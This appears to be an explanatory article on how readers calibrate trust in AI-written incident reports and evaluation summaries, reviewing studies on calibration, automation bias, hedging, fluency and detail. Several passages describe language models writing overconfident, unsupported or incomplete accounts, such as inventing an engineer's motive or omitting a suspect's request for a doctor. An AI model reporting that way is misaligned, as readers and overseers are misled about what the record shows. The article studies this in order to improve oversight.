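# How readers calibrate trust in AI-written incident reports and evaluation summaries

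## What it means to trust a report the right amount

Organisations now use large language models, which are computer programs that generate text, to write reports. A police department can use one to draft an officer's account of an arrest from body camera audio. Security teams use them to summarise break-ins, and AI companies use them to summarise tests of other models. Software agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, finish a job by writing an account of what they did. The reader of each report has to decide how much to believe it. Researchers call the general problem trust calibration, which means matching belief in a system's output to how good the output is.

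Every AI-written report involves a record, a model and a reader. The record is the evidence, such as footage, server logs, transcripts or test results. The model turns the record into a report, which is usually far shorter and easier to read. The reader has the report but may not have the record.

An officer who signs a drafted police report, and who was at the scene and can replay the footage, is a signer. A manager who receives a two-page summary of a break-in and has no access to the logs is a report-only reader. An investigator who has every log may be an overloaded reader, because the logs run to a hundred thousand pages. She can open any page but can't read them all, so she has to choose where to look, and she will often choose based on the report itself. People also move between these positions. An officer with forty reports to sign by the end of the day is formally a signer but in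 practice closer to an overloaded reader.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a reader writes a percentage beside each claim in a report for how likely it is to be true, and someone then checks each claim against the record. The reader is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims they marked 80% turn out to be true, and likewise for other percentages. The reader overtrusts the report if their average confidence is higher than the share of claims that are true.

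*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) defines calibration for a whole system, as the alignment between what people think it can do and how it performs. Readers of reports need to calibrate their trust in each claim, because a single report can mix sound claims with false ones.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the claims into groups by the confidence the reader gave them. In each group, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of claims that are true, ignoring whether the gap is up or down. Then average the gaps, weighting each group by the number of claims in it. In symbols:

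ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |cₖ − pₖ|

Here N is the number of claims in the report, nₖ is the number in group k, cₖ is the reader's average confidence in those nₖ claims, and pₖ is the share of them that are true. A perfectly calibrated reader has an ECE of 0.

Discrimination is a different ability, that of giving true claims more confidence than false ones. Its usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve in question plots the share of true claims that a reader accepts against the share of false claims that she accepts, as she lowers the confidence she demands before accepting anything. The area beneath it has a simpler meaning. Pick one true claim and one false claim at random; the AUC is the probability that the reader gave the true one the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

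AUC = P(t > f) + ½ × P(t = f)

where t is her confidence in the true claim and f her confidence in the false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and an AUC of 1 means that she put every true claim above every false one. Mark Steyvers and colleagues use both measures in their experiments on how people judge a language model's answers.

The two can differ widely. For example, three people read a report that makes 100 claims, 80 of which are true.

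| Reader | Confidence in each claim | Average confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% for every claim | 95% | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| B | 80% for every claim | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 95% for true claims, 20% for false ones | 80% | 0.08 | 1 |

Reader A overtrusts the report by 15 points. Reader B is 80% confident in every claim, and 80% of the claims are true, so B's error is zero. Reader C is 95% confident in each of the 80 true claims, which is 5 points too low, and 20% confident in each of the 20 false ones, which is 20 points too high. Her average error is therefore 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08, or 8 points. But C ranks the true claim higher in all 1,600 possible pairs of a true and a false claim, while A and B give both claims in every pair the same confidence.

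B has the best calibration score of the three readers, but a reader needs more than calibration. B could have arrived at 80% without opening the report, just by knowing how often the model's claims are correct. If each reader has time to check 20 claims against the record, C checks the 20 she doubts and finds every error, while B has no reason to prefer one claim to another, picks at random, and finds four on average.

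A high AUC is not enough either. A reader who gives 60% to every true claim and 55% to every false one also has an AUC of 1. But her ECE is 0.43, and if she acts only on claims she thinks are at least 70% likely, she won't act on any of the report's claims.

Both measures also depend on how one divides a report into claims, and there is no obviously right way to divide it. They weight all claims equally, so the colour of a car counts as much as whether the driver had a gun.

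### Unsupported statements and omissions

ECE and AUC are calculated from the claims in a report, so they miss omissions, which include some of the worst failures. An omission is something important in the record that the report leaves out. An unsupported statement is a claim that the record contradicts or does not contain, such as a draft's claim that a suspect ran away when the footage shows him standing still. If every claim in a report is true, a reader who gives each one 100% confidence has an ECE of zero, even if the report omits the one fact that would change the reader's mind.

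A reader who has only the report can question an unsupported statement more easily than an omission. The statement may clash with another sentence or with what she knows of the world, and she can ask for the evidence behind it. But if two arrests are alike except that one suspect asks for a doctor, and the model leaves out the request, the two reports could be identical, word for word. She could not tell which arrest she was reading about, however carefully she read. She may still suspect a gap if she knows what such reports normally contain. If arrest reports in her city always state whether anyone was hurt, a report without that line will look odd to her, though she still cannot tell what information is missing.

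A signer can find both kinds of failure by checking the record, but may not do so. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) gave 34 people eight tasks each. The participants built question-and-answer dialogues from a reference document, using answers drafted by a language model. They had the document and were asked to correct the drafts against it, but the finished text was still significantly worse when a draft contained hallucinations (material the model had invented). Participants often wrote a correct answer of their own and then added the model's answer after it, even where the two conflicted. The study's scoring rubric separates faithfulness (how closely a text agrees with its source) from completeness, which is close to the distinction between unsupported statements and omissions.

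### Automation bias

Psychologists described this sort of lapse long before language models existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and to miss whatever the system missed. The classic demonstration is a study that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, which used a simulated flight task. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this work, describes the task in detail.

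Eighty students each sat at a screen with four panels. In one panel, they used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which demanded the most constant attention. Two others showed a map and a set of gauges, and the students had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. For half of the students, the fourth panel showed messages from an automated aid that announced each event and the right response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but the map and gauges never would.

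The eight trials included 100 events, and the aid stayed silent on six of those events. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six, so they caught 97%. Students with the aid missed 2.44 and caught 59%, although both groups could see the gauges and map. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, or 65%.

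Skitka's discussion section gives the aided group's success rate on the six silent events as 65%, but the mean of 2.44 misses in her results works out to 59%. The 65% may be the figure for wrong instructions, reported here by mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an account of the journal article, reports that the aided students missed 41% of the events, which agrees with the mean.

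The gauges and map correspond to the record. The aid's failures to alert the students correspond to omissions in a report, and its wrong instructions to unsupported statements. The comparison is imperfect because a gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds at most and the students also had a joystick to attend to, whereas an officer can replay footage as often as she likes. Divided attention probably doesn't fully explain automation bias, though. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found the bias in people with only one task, such as looking for cancer on medical scans.

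Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it. The aid was right most of the time and helped when it was right. It hurt their performance on the few events that it missed or got wrong.

Skitka then tried some obvious remedies on 144 more students. Some worked in pairs. Some learned in training that they must verify every message, and others also heard about automation bias and how to avoid it. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with each message. None of this significantly changed how many unannounced events they missed, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Training affected only how many wrong instructions they followed. The failure of the "Verify" prompt is not very surprising, since it appeared only with messages and the aid sent no message about the events it missed.

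Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak form, in which people do not consult readily available evidence, and a strong form, in which they know of contrary evidence but follow the machine anyway. Both forms require that the person have access to such evidence. Under this definition, a reader who has only the report and believes a false claim in it is not showing automation bias, because she had no other evidence to check, though she may well be trusting the report too much. The definition also excludes errors caused by an unreasonable workload, which would rule out many of an overloaded reader's mistakes.

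Urging people to check more carefully might help someone who signs the report, but it doesn't help a reader who has only the report. That reader needs either a better report or access to the record.

### Stated trust and reliance

Reliance means acting on a report by signing it, forwarding it, or closing the case because of it. People can do all of these with a report they say they do not trust much.

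Skitka's students are an example. In a questionnaire after the flight task, those with the aid underrated it, estimating on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. By their own estimate, anyone who waited for the aid would miss about one event in five, yet they missed far more of the unannounced events than students without an aid. Professional pilots did much the same in a related simulator study that Aviation Today describes. Nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. The same pilots wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

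The limited evidence from newer AI systems is consistent with this. Fike and colleagues reviewed six studies of AI advice under risk or conflicting information. In one of them, a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, participants' reliance on the system fell less than their trust ratings did after they saw it make errors. In another 2024 experiment, Fahnenstich and colleagues found that higher risk changed stated trust more than behaviour. The other four studies did not directly measure what people did after an error, so the review's general finding rests on two experiments, mainly the first.

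*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study of students based on interviews and think-aloud sessions, reports a sharper split between trust and reliance. The students trusted AI systems less than human experts but relied on the AI systems more. This evidence is qualitative, and asking a person for help has social downsides that opening a report does not, so the split may differ in size for readers of reports.

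*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that trust guides the intention to rely on a system, but people also rely on one to save time or reduce their workload. This general explanation seems to apply here too. An officer at the end of a shift may think poorly of a draft and sign it anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that someone may also trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without having properly assessed its advice. The paper treats trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a case-by-case decision, and recommends considering reliance separately.

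A full test of readers' trust would therefore record how confident they were in each claim, what they then did, and whether the claim was true. As far as Fike and colleagues know, none of the six studies in their review carried out a formal calibration analysis.

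## How answer length and stated confidence change belief

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measures how well people's trust in a language model's answers is calibrated. The researchers asked people how likely the answers were to be right, then compared those estimates with whether the answers were right and with the model's own confidence. Announcing the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025), reported that people generally overestimate how accurate these models are. The full results are more mixed, and the most useful ones concern which answers people believe.

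### How the experiments worked

In the study, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test that runs from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions in a few words each. The paper calls this model GPT-4o, but GPT-4o mini is a smaller version.

The main experiments had 301 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They never saw the model's own confidence, and the trivia group was told not to look anything up. Their position was much like that of someone reading a report without access to the underlying record.

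The researchers calculated a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it produces text. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one. If a model gave A a probability of 0.40 and the other three letters a combined 0.40, its confidence in A would be 0.40 / 0.80, or 0.50. Trivia questions have no options to compare, so the researchers showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was true or false. They used the probability of "true" as its confidence, after rescaling the probabilities of "true" and "false" to add up to one.

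The researchers also chose questions to give a roughly even spread of confidence, which made the sample unusually hard. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 questions they were drawn from. Someone with a fair idea of how the model usually performs would have overestimated its accuracy on this sample. The amount of overtrust in the study therefore depends partly on this selection.

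### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence, measured by comparing the calibration error (ECE) of the two. The discrimination gap is the same comparison using AUC, the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one. The last column of the table comes from a later experiment, in which the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence.

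| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, the calibration gap was 0.160 for GPT-3.5 and 0.137 for PaLM 2, but only 0.024 for GPT-4o mini. The last figure is misleading because the gap is based on expected calibration error, which does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. GPT-4o mini was somewhat underconfident, while its readers were often overconfident. On a separate measure that counts only overconfidence, the readers scored 0.084 and the model 0.008.

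The discrimination gap is the more robust finding. It was between 0.144 and 0.188 for all three models. The difficulty of the sample can't explain it, because the models' own confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well on the same questions, while readers did only a little better than chance. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly had an AUC of 0.600 when judging GPT-3.5's answers on it, against 0.579 for the others, a difference too small to count as evidence that they judged better.

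### Longer explanations

In the next experiment, another 179 participants saw explanations in nine versions, which combined three lengths with three levels of stated confidence. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest had about nine words and gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure the answer is [B]".

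People believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the bare sentence. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare sentences, and the statistical test supported there being no real difference. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people were reading shallowly and treating length as a sign of accuracy.

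That may be right, but the long explanations also gave reasons, which the nine-word sentence did not, so some of the extra confidence may have come from having any reasons to read. Comparing long explanations with short ones is a better test of length, because both gave reasons. The evidence for a difference between those two was weaker than for the difference between the nine-word sentence and a short explanation, but still strong by the usual standard.

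Later studies agree that explanations persuade readers, but they don't fully agree on whether explanations help readers judge if an answer is correct. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw the full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

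In the study by Palod and colleagues, a one-sided argument raised acceptance of correct answers from 61% to 75%, and acceptance of wrong answers from about 53% to 58% (calculated from their accuracy figures). These results are more favorable than their description of the reasoning and the one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative". Arguments on both sides were the only format that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers, to about 47%, while acceptance of correct ones rose to 68%. With 25 people in each group, though, a difference of five or six points could easily be chance. The study is a reason to try two-sided explanations in a larger experiment, but it doesn't settle whether ordinary explanations carry useful information.

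### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Stated confidence had a strong effect in the nine-version experiment. People gave the lowest probabilities to answers that began "I am not sure", higher ones to "I am somewhat sure" and the highest to "I am sure". This held for all three models. If people respond to such phrases, readers should be better calibrated when a model uses them accurately.

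Steyvers and colleagues tested this idea by simulation. They kept only those of their existing ratings in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence in that answer. Both measures improved for every model, as the table shows. Matched wording closed about 65% of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o mini.

The researchers chose the cut-off points between phrases to get the best scores on the same data, which inflates the improvement but doesn't account for all of it. Averaged over every cut-off they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was still 0.649 and the ECE 0.203, both better than with default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results. But no participant spent a session reading only well-matched wording, so the study can't show whether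 people would get better at using it with practice or stop noticing it.

Matched wording did not make participants' final answers more accurate either. After rating each of the model's multiple-choice answers, participants gave their own, and 82% of the time they chose the same one as the model. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Their final answers didn't improve because they could tell which of the model's answers to doubt but had no better ones to give. A reader with access to the record would at least know which claims to check against it.

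### How a number becomes a phrase

The rule uses two confidence cut-offs to choose the wording. An answer gets "I am not sure" if the model's confidence is at or below the lower cut-off, "I am sure" if it is above the higher one, and "I am somewhat sure" otherwise. The best cut-offs were 0.65 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.50 and 0.70 for PaLM 2, and 0.50 and 0.60 for GPT-4o mini. An answer with a confidence of 0.62 would therefore come with "I am not sure" from GPT-3.5, "I am somewhat sure" from PaLM 2, and "I am sure" from GPT-4o mini.

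GPT-3.5 tended to be overconfident and GPT-4o mini underconfident, so the same confidence score meant a different chance of being correct for each model. A developer therefore can't pick confidence cut-offs by intuition or copy them from another model. Someone first has to check a large set of the model's answers against the truth. For a tool that writes reports, this means checking many of its claims against the records behind them.

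The developer also needs a confidence figure that helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Asking a model to state its confidence is easier than reading token probabilities, but it may not work. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes tests in which models' stated confidence was close to chance at separating right from wrong answers. On the same questions, simple classifiers that used the models' internal activity scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a version of AUC. The paper's own experiments use Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and larger ones may do better.

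The phrase also has to mean the same thing to the reader as it does in the rule. One way to check is to ask people, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) did. The study had a model write 50 versions of the same answer at five levels of confidence, from high to a refusal to answer, and then had people annotate them.

Leaving the choice of words to the model is riskier. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank probability words in much the same order as people but attach higher probabilities to them. If a model used "likely" to mean 85% and its readers took it to mean 70%, they would be too doubtful. A model summarising an analyst's note could also treat an "unlikely" breach as more probable than the analyst meant. Both examples are extrapolations, because the paper measured only how models interpret these words.

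Finally, adding the phrase should not change the claim. Steyvers and colleagues produced most of their explanations by telling the model to explain why it was or wasn't sure, and they print the results for one physics question. Two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When asked for a very short explanation of why it was not sure, the model wrote that the carts might have different velocities and ended by naming a wrong option as correct. In a report, that would be an unsupported statement made only because someone asked for caution. It seems safer to settle the claim first and add the phrase separately.

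### Statements with no stated confidence

Most sentences in a report contain no expression of confidence. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found the same of models' answers in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They put 284 MMLU questions to nine models available in 2023. When they did not ask about certainty, only 5% of the answers contained any expression of it. When they did ask, 65% of the answers contained one, but the models used confident phrases more often than uncertain ones, and 47% of the answers with confident phrases were wrong.

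Models' reluctance to hedge seems to come partly from training. Developers commonly train a model on people's choices between pairs of responses, often using a second model, called a reward model, that predicts which response people would prefer. Zhou and colleagues found that one open reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human choices used to train it showed a much smaller bias against hedges, which appeared in 5.02% of the texts people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the same kind of training favours long explanations because people tend to prefer them.

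Readers treat a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game in which an AI agent began to answer a hard question about a capital city. The players saw only the opening words, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. They relied on both confident and plain openings nearly 90% of the time, and on hedged openings about 10% of the time.

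In a longer version of the game, players saw the full answers and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. When Marvin's wording always matched his accuracy, they made the right choice 97% of the time. This is some evidence that people can learn to use well-matched wording, though no real model's wording matches its accuracy perfectly, as Marvin's did. Another group saw five confidently worded wrong answers among the first 20 questions, and averaged only 86% even in the rounds where the wording was accurate. A group that instead saw five hedged but correct answers recovered to 98%. If a tool starts out overconfident, its readers may therefore still be worse at judging it after its developer fixes the problem.

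*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) extended this work to newer models and other languages. When GPT-4o used a strongly confident phrase, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. The figure for the 2023 models was 47%, although the questions and prompts differed. In a version of the trivia game with bilingual players, people relied on confident phrases 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. They were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, where hedging is common in ordinary speech. A hedge that makes readers of an English report cautious may therefore have less effect in a Japanese translation.

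### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested two kinds of hedge on 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. For some participants, half of the engine's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For others, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Unlike the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study, these participants could check the answers, either by following the links in them or by searching the internet.

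| Condition | Agreed with the AI | Own answer correct | Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 |
| No AI | not comparable | 74.2% | not asked |

First-person hedges changed all three measures significantly, while impersonal hedges changed none significantly. But the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly on any of these measures, so the results do not show that saying "I" makes a hedge more effective. When hedged answers are compared with unhedged ones within each group, the impersonal hedge reduced agreement significantly, from 84.7% to 70.9%, while the first-person hedge's reduction, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant. The one clear difference between the two kinds was that people were less willing to use the system again after first-person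 hedges.

Accuracy rose even though the researchers placed hedges without regard to whether an answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong, so anything that made people check more was likely to help. In the first-person group, 34.1% reported doing their own search when the answer had a hedge, against 23.0% when it didn't. With an accurate system, hedges placed at random would mostly have wasted people's time. People with no AI were right 74.2% of the time, slightly more often than any group that had it.

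Steyvers et al., Zhou et al. and Kim et al. all found that people believe or rely on hedged answers less. Older research on human writing had mixed results. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) cites studies in which hedges made arguments less persuasive and their writers less credible, and another in which readers trusted descriptions of medical research more when they included hedges. Readers seem to accept hedges where they expect uncertainty. They may expect it in an incident report written the morning after a break-in, but none of these experiments tested such a report.

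### Applying the results to reports

The result most likely to apply to these reports is that readers take plain statements as confident. A report consists mostly of plain statements, and a model can write "the attacker entered through the mail server" whether the evidence in the logs is conclusive or weak. Hedging some claims might even make the others look more certain than they are.

The effect of length is harder to transfer to reports. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, a longer text used more words to explain one answer. A longer report usually covers more events, so a reader may have good reason to trust it more than a short one. The study's questions also had short answers known to be right or wrong, its readers were mostly not experts, and newer models have replaced all three it used. Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to longer answers.

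Matching a report's wording to the model's confidence is hard in practice because a report has no options A to D from which to read a probability. A developer could split a draft into separate claims and ask the model whether each is true, as the researchers did with trivia answers. But the developer would then have to decide where to put the hedges, and their placement affects how people use the answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with an AI system more overall. Showing it for the relations within an answer made them check outside sources less, whereas Kim and colleagues found that people checked more when hedges were in the first person. Scoring claims also can't produce a hedge for something the report leaves out.

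First-person hedges are also a problem in police reports, where "I" normally means the officer. If a model drafted "I am not sure whether he was holding anything", a prosecutor would read it as the officer's doubt, even if the officer saw the man's hands clearly and the doubt came only from a poor recording.

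## How fluent prose and specific detail change belief

Fluent prose and specific details tend to make a text more convincing, as do length and stated confidence. Language models readily produce fluent, detailed text whether or not the record supports it. Most of the research on fluency and detail predates language models and used trivia, court cases and short scenarios rather than reports.

### Ease of reading

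People can mistake processing fluency, the ease with which they read and understand a text, for a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* by showing 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background and varying only the colour of the words. Some statements were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones more often than that. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

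Making a statement easier to read may not reliably make it seem truer. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies modelled on a colour-contrast experiment. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast made reading easier, but they were no more likely to judge those statements true. A meta-analysis of these results and published studies suggested that the effect is less robust than researchers had thought.

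Repeating a statement also makes it easier to process, and the evidence that repetition affects belief is much stronger. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found that people rated repeated statements as truer by 0.37 standard deviations, though the size of the effect varied a lot between studies. An incident report often gives the same cause in its summary, timeline and conclusion. A reader might find the cause more convincing by the third mention, even if all three rest on one inference by the model. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in these studies was reading an incident report.

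Readers have some reason to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth, because an account that is coherent and fits what they already know is both easier to read and more likely to be true. *Reversing the Truth Effect* argues that people learn this link from experience. In one of its experiments, a training phase changed the relationship between ease and truth, which reversed the usual tendency to judge easier statements as true. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency*, found the link harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. An officer who often compares drafts with footage might learn that a smooth draft is no more accurate than a clumsy one. A reader who has only the report has little chance to learn this, because she rarely finds out which drafts were wrong.

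### Trivial details in testimony

The best-known experiments on detail come from mock trials. Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes a 1989 study by Bell and Loftus in which college students read a summary of a criminal case. The prosecution's eyewitness said the defendant was the culprit, and the defence's eyewitness said he was not. In one version, the defence's witness recalled that the culprit had dropped "a few store items". In the other, she recalled a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi. With the vague version, 47% of the students voted guilty, compared with 6% with the detailed version.

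That difference appeared only when the prosecution's witness admitted that she could not remember the items. When nobody asked her about them, the sweets and the drink made no significant difference to the verdict. The students seem to have used the details to decide which witness had the better memory. A manager with a single incident report has no second account to compare it with, so her situation is closer to the version in which nobody asked. In another experiment in the same study, though, irrelevant details from the prosecution's witness did change judgements of guilt.

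Other results are weaker. According to Bell, four studies by Bell and Jones in 1994 found no significant effect of minor details on how honest a person seemed. He also cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which people who correctly identified a culprit had worse memory for peripheral details than people who did not. If that is generally true, the jurors who trusted the detailed witness drew the wrong conclusion about her memory for faces.

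Making wording more concrete without adding information does very little to change belief. In 2010, Hansen and Wänke reported that people were more likely to believe that a poet "wrote" a play than that the play "is by" the poet, with an effect of 0.48 standard deviations in a sample of 46. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment with about five times as many people, once in classrooms and once online, and found effects of 0.08 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero. A model's tendency to use vivid verbs is therefore probably not much of a concern. This conclusion doesn't extend to details that add information to an account.

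### Detailed scenarios

Adding a detail to a story can never make the story more likely to be true. If A and B are two events, the chance that both happened is at most the chance that A happened:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error they named the conjunction fallacy. Their most famous problem describes Linda as 31, outspoken and concerned with social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Physicians made the same error in their own field, ranking an unlikely symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone in 91% of cases on average.

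Their studies of forecasts are closer to incident reports, because the added detail was a possible cause of the event. Some participants estimated the chance of an event in the following year, and others estimated the chance of the same event together with a possible cause.

| Event | Participants | Event alone | Event with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood drowning over 1,000 people in North America | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% (earthquake in California) |
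| Break in diplomatic relations between the US and the Soviet Union | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% (Russian invasion of Poland) |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% (dramatic rise in oil prices) |

The forecasters were attending an international congress on forecasting, and most of them forecast professionally. They still rated an invasion and a diplomatic break together as more than three times as probable as the diplomatic break alone.

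Adding a motive had a similar effect. Students read about a businessman convicted of smuggling and ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation by likelihood. In one group, 23% ranked the statement that he had killed an employee above the statement that he was a drug addict. For another group, the first statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, and 50% ranked it above drug addiction. Tversky and Kahneman observe that a motive has this effect when it is plausible but would not have occurred to the reader unprompted.

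Critics have argued that some people who appear to fail the Linda problem may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their answer is not an error. This objection is weaker for the forecast and murder examples, because each participant saw only one version and had nothing to contrast it with. Statistical training helps when people can see both versions. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% made the error on Linda. But someone reading a report never sees the shorter version beside the longer one, so nothing prompts them to apply the rule.

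Suppose a log shows that an engineer switched off an alert, and the model writes that he did so because it had been going off all night. If the log contains nothing about his reasons, that explanation is unsupported. It also makes it easier to believe that he switched off the alert, since readers now have a reason for it. Tversky and Kahneman make the same point about lawyers, who can make a case more convincing by guessing at a motive, even though each guess can only lower the probability that the whole story is true.

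### The chance that every detail is right

Take a report with ten details, each 95% likely to be right. If errors in them are independent, the chance that all ten are right is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If a report contains ten independent details, each 95% likely to be right, there is a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. With twenty such details, that chance rises to 64%. A reader who is correctly 95% confident in each detail would therefore be badly overconfident if they were also 95% confident that the whole report is right.

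Errors in real reports are often not independent. If a model transcribes a name wrongly once, it may repeat the mistake in five sentences. When errors cluster, more reports are entirely right, and the bad ones contain more mistakes. If the ten details are always right or wrong together, the chance that all are right is 95%. Under any pattern of errors, that chance is at least 50%, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of ten 5% chances. Whether an error matters depends on which detail is wrong. A wrong street number may be harmless in an account of a burglary but disastrous in an application for a search warrant.

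### Detail as evidence about the writer

Jurors who trust a detailed witness are not necessarily making a mistake. Detail can be real evidence that a witness is accurate, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Suppose that a juror starts out 70% confident that a witness is accurate. Accurate witnesses mention a detail of some kind 60% of the time, and inaccurate ones 30%. When this witness mentions one, the juror's confidence should become:

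(0.70 × 0.60) / (0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.42 / 0.51 ≈ 0.82

Suppose a juror is 70% confident that a witness's account is accurate, and the witness then supplies a specific detail. If accurate witnesses supply such details 60% of the time and inaccurate ones 30% of the time, her confidence should rise to 82% (0.42 / 0.51), because an accurate witness is twice as likely to supply the detail. If a writer supplies such details 60% of the time whether or not the account is accurate, her confidence should stay at 70% (0.42 / 0.60). If she treats the writer's detail as she would a human witness's, she will be 82% confident and so will overtrust the account by 12 points.

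This is consistent with the example of the ten details. The earlier calculation gave the chance that every detail in a list is correct, while Bayes' rule here gives the chance that the witness is generally accurate. A long list of details may be good evidence that a witness is reliable even if the list probably contains an error.

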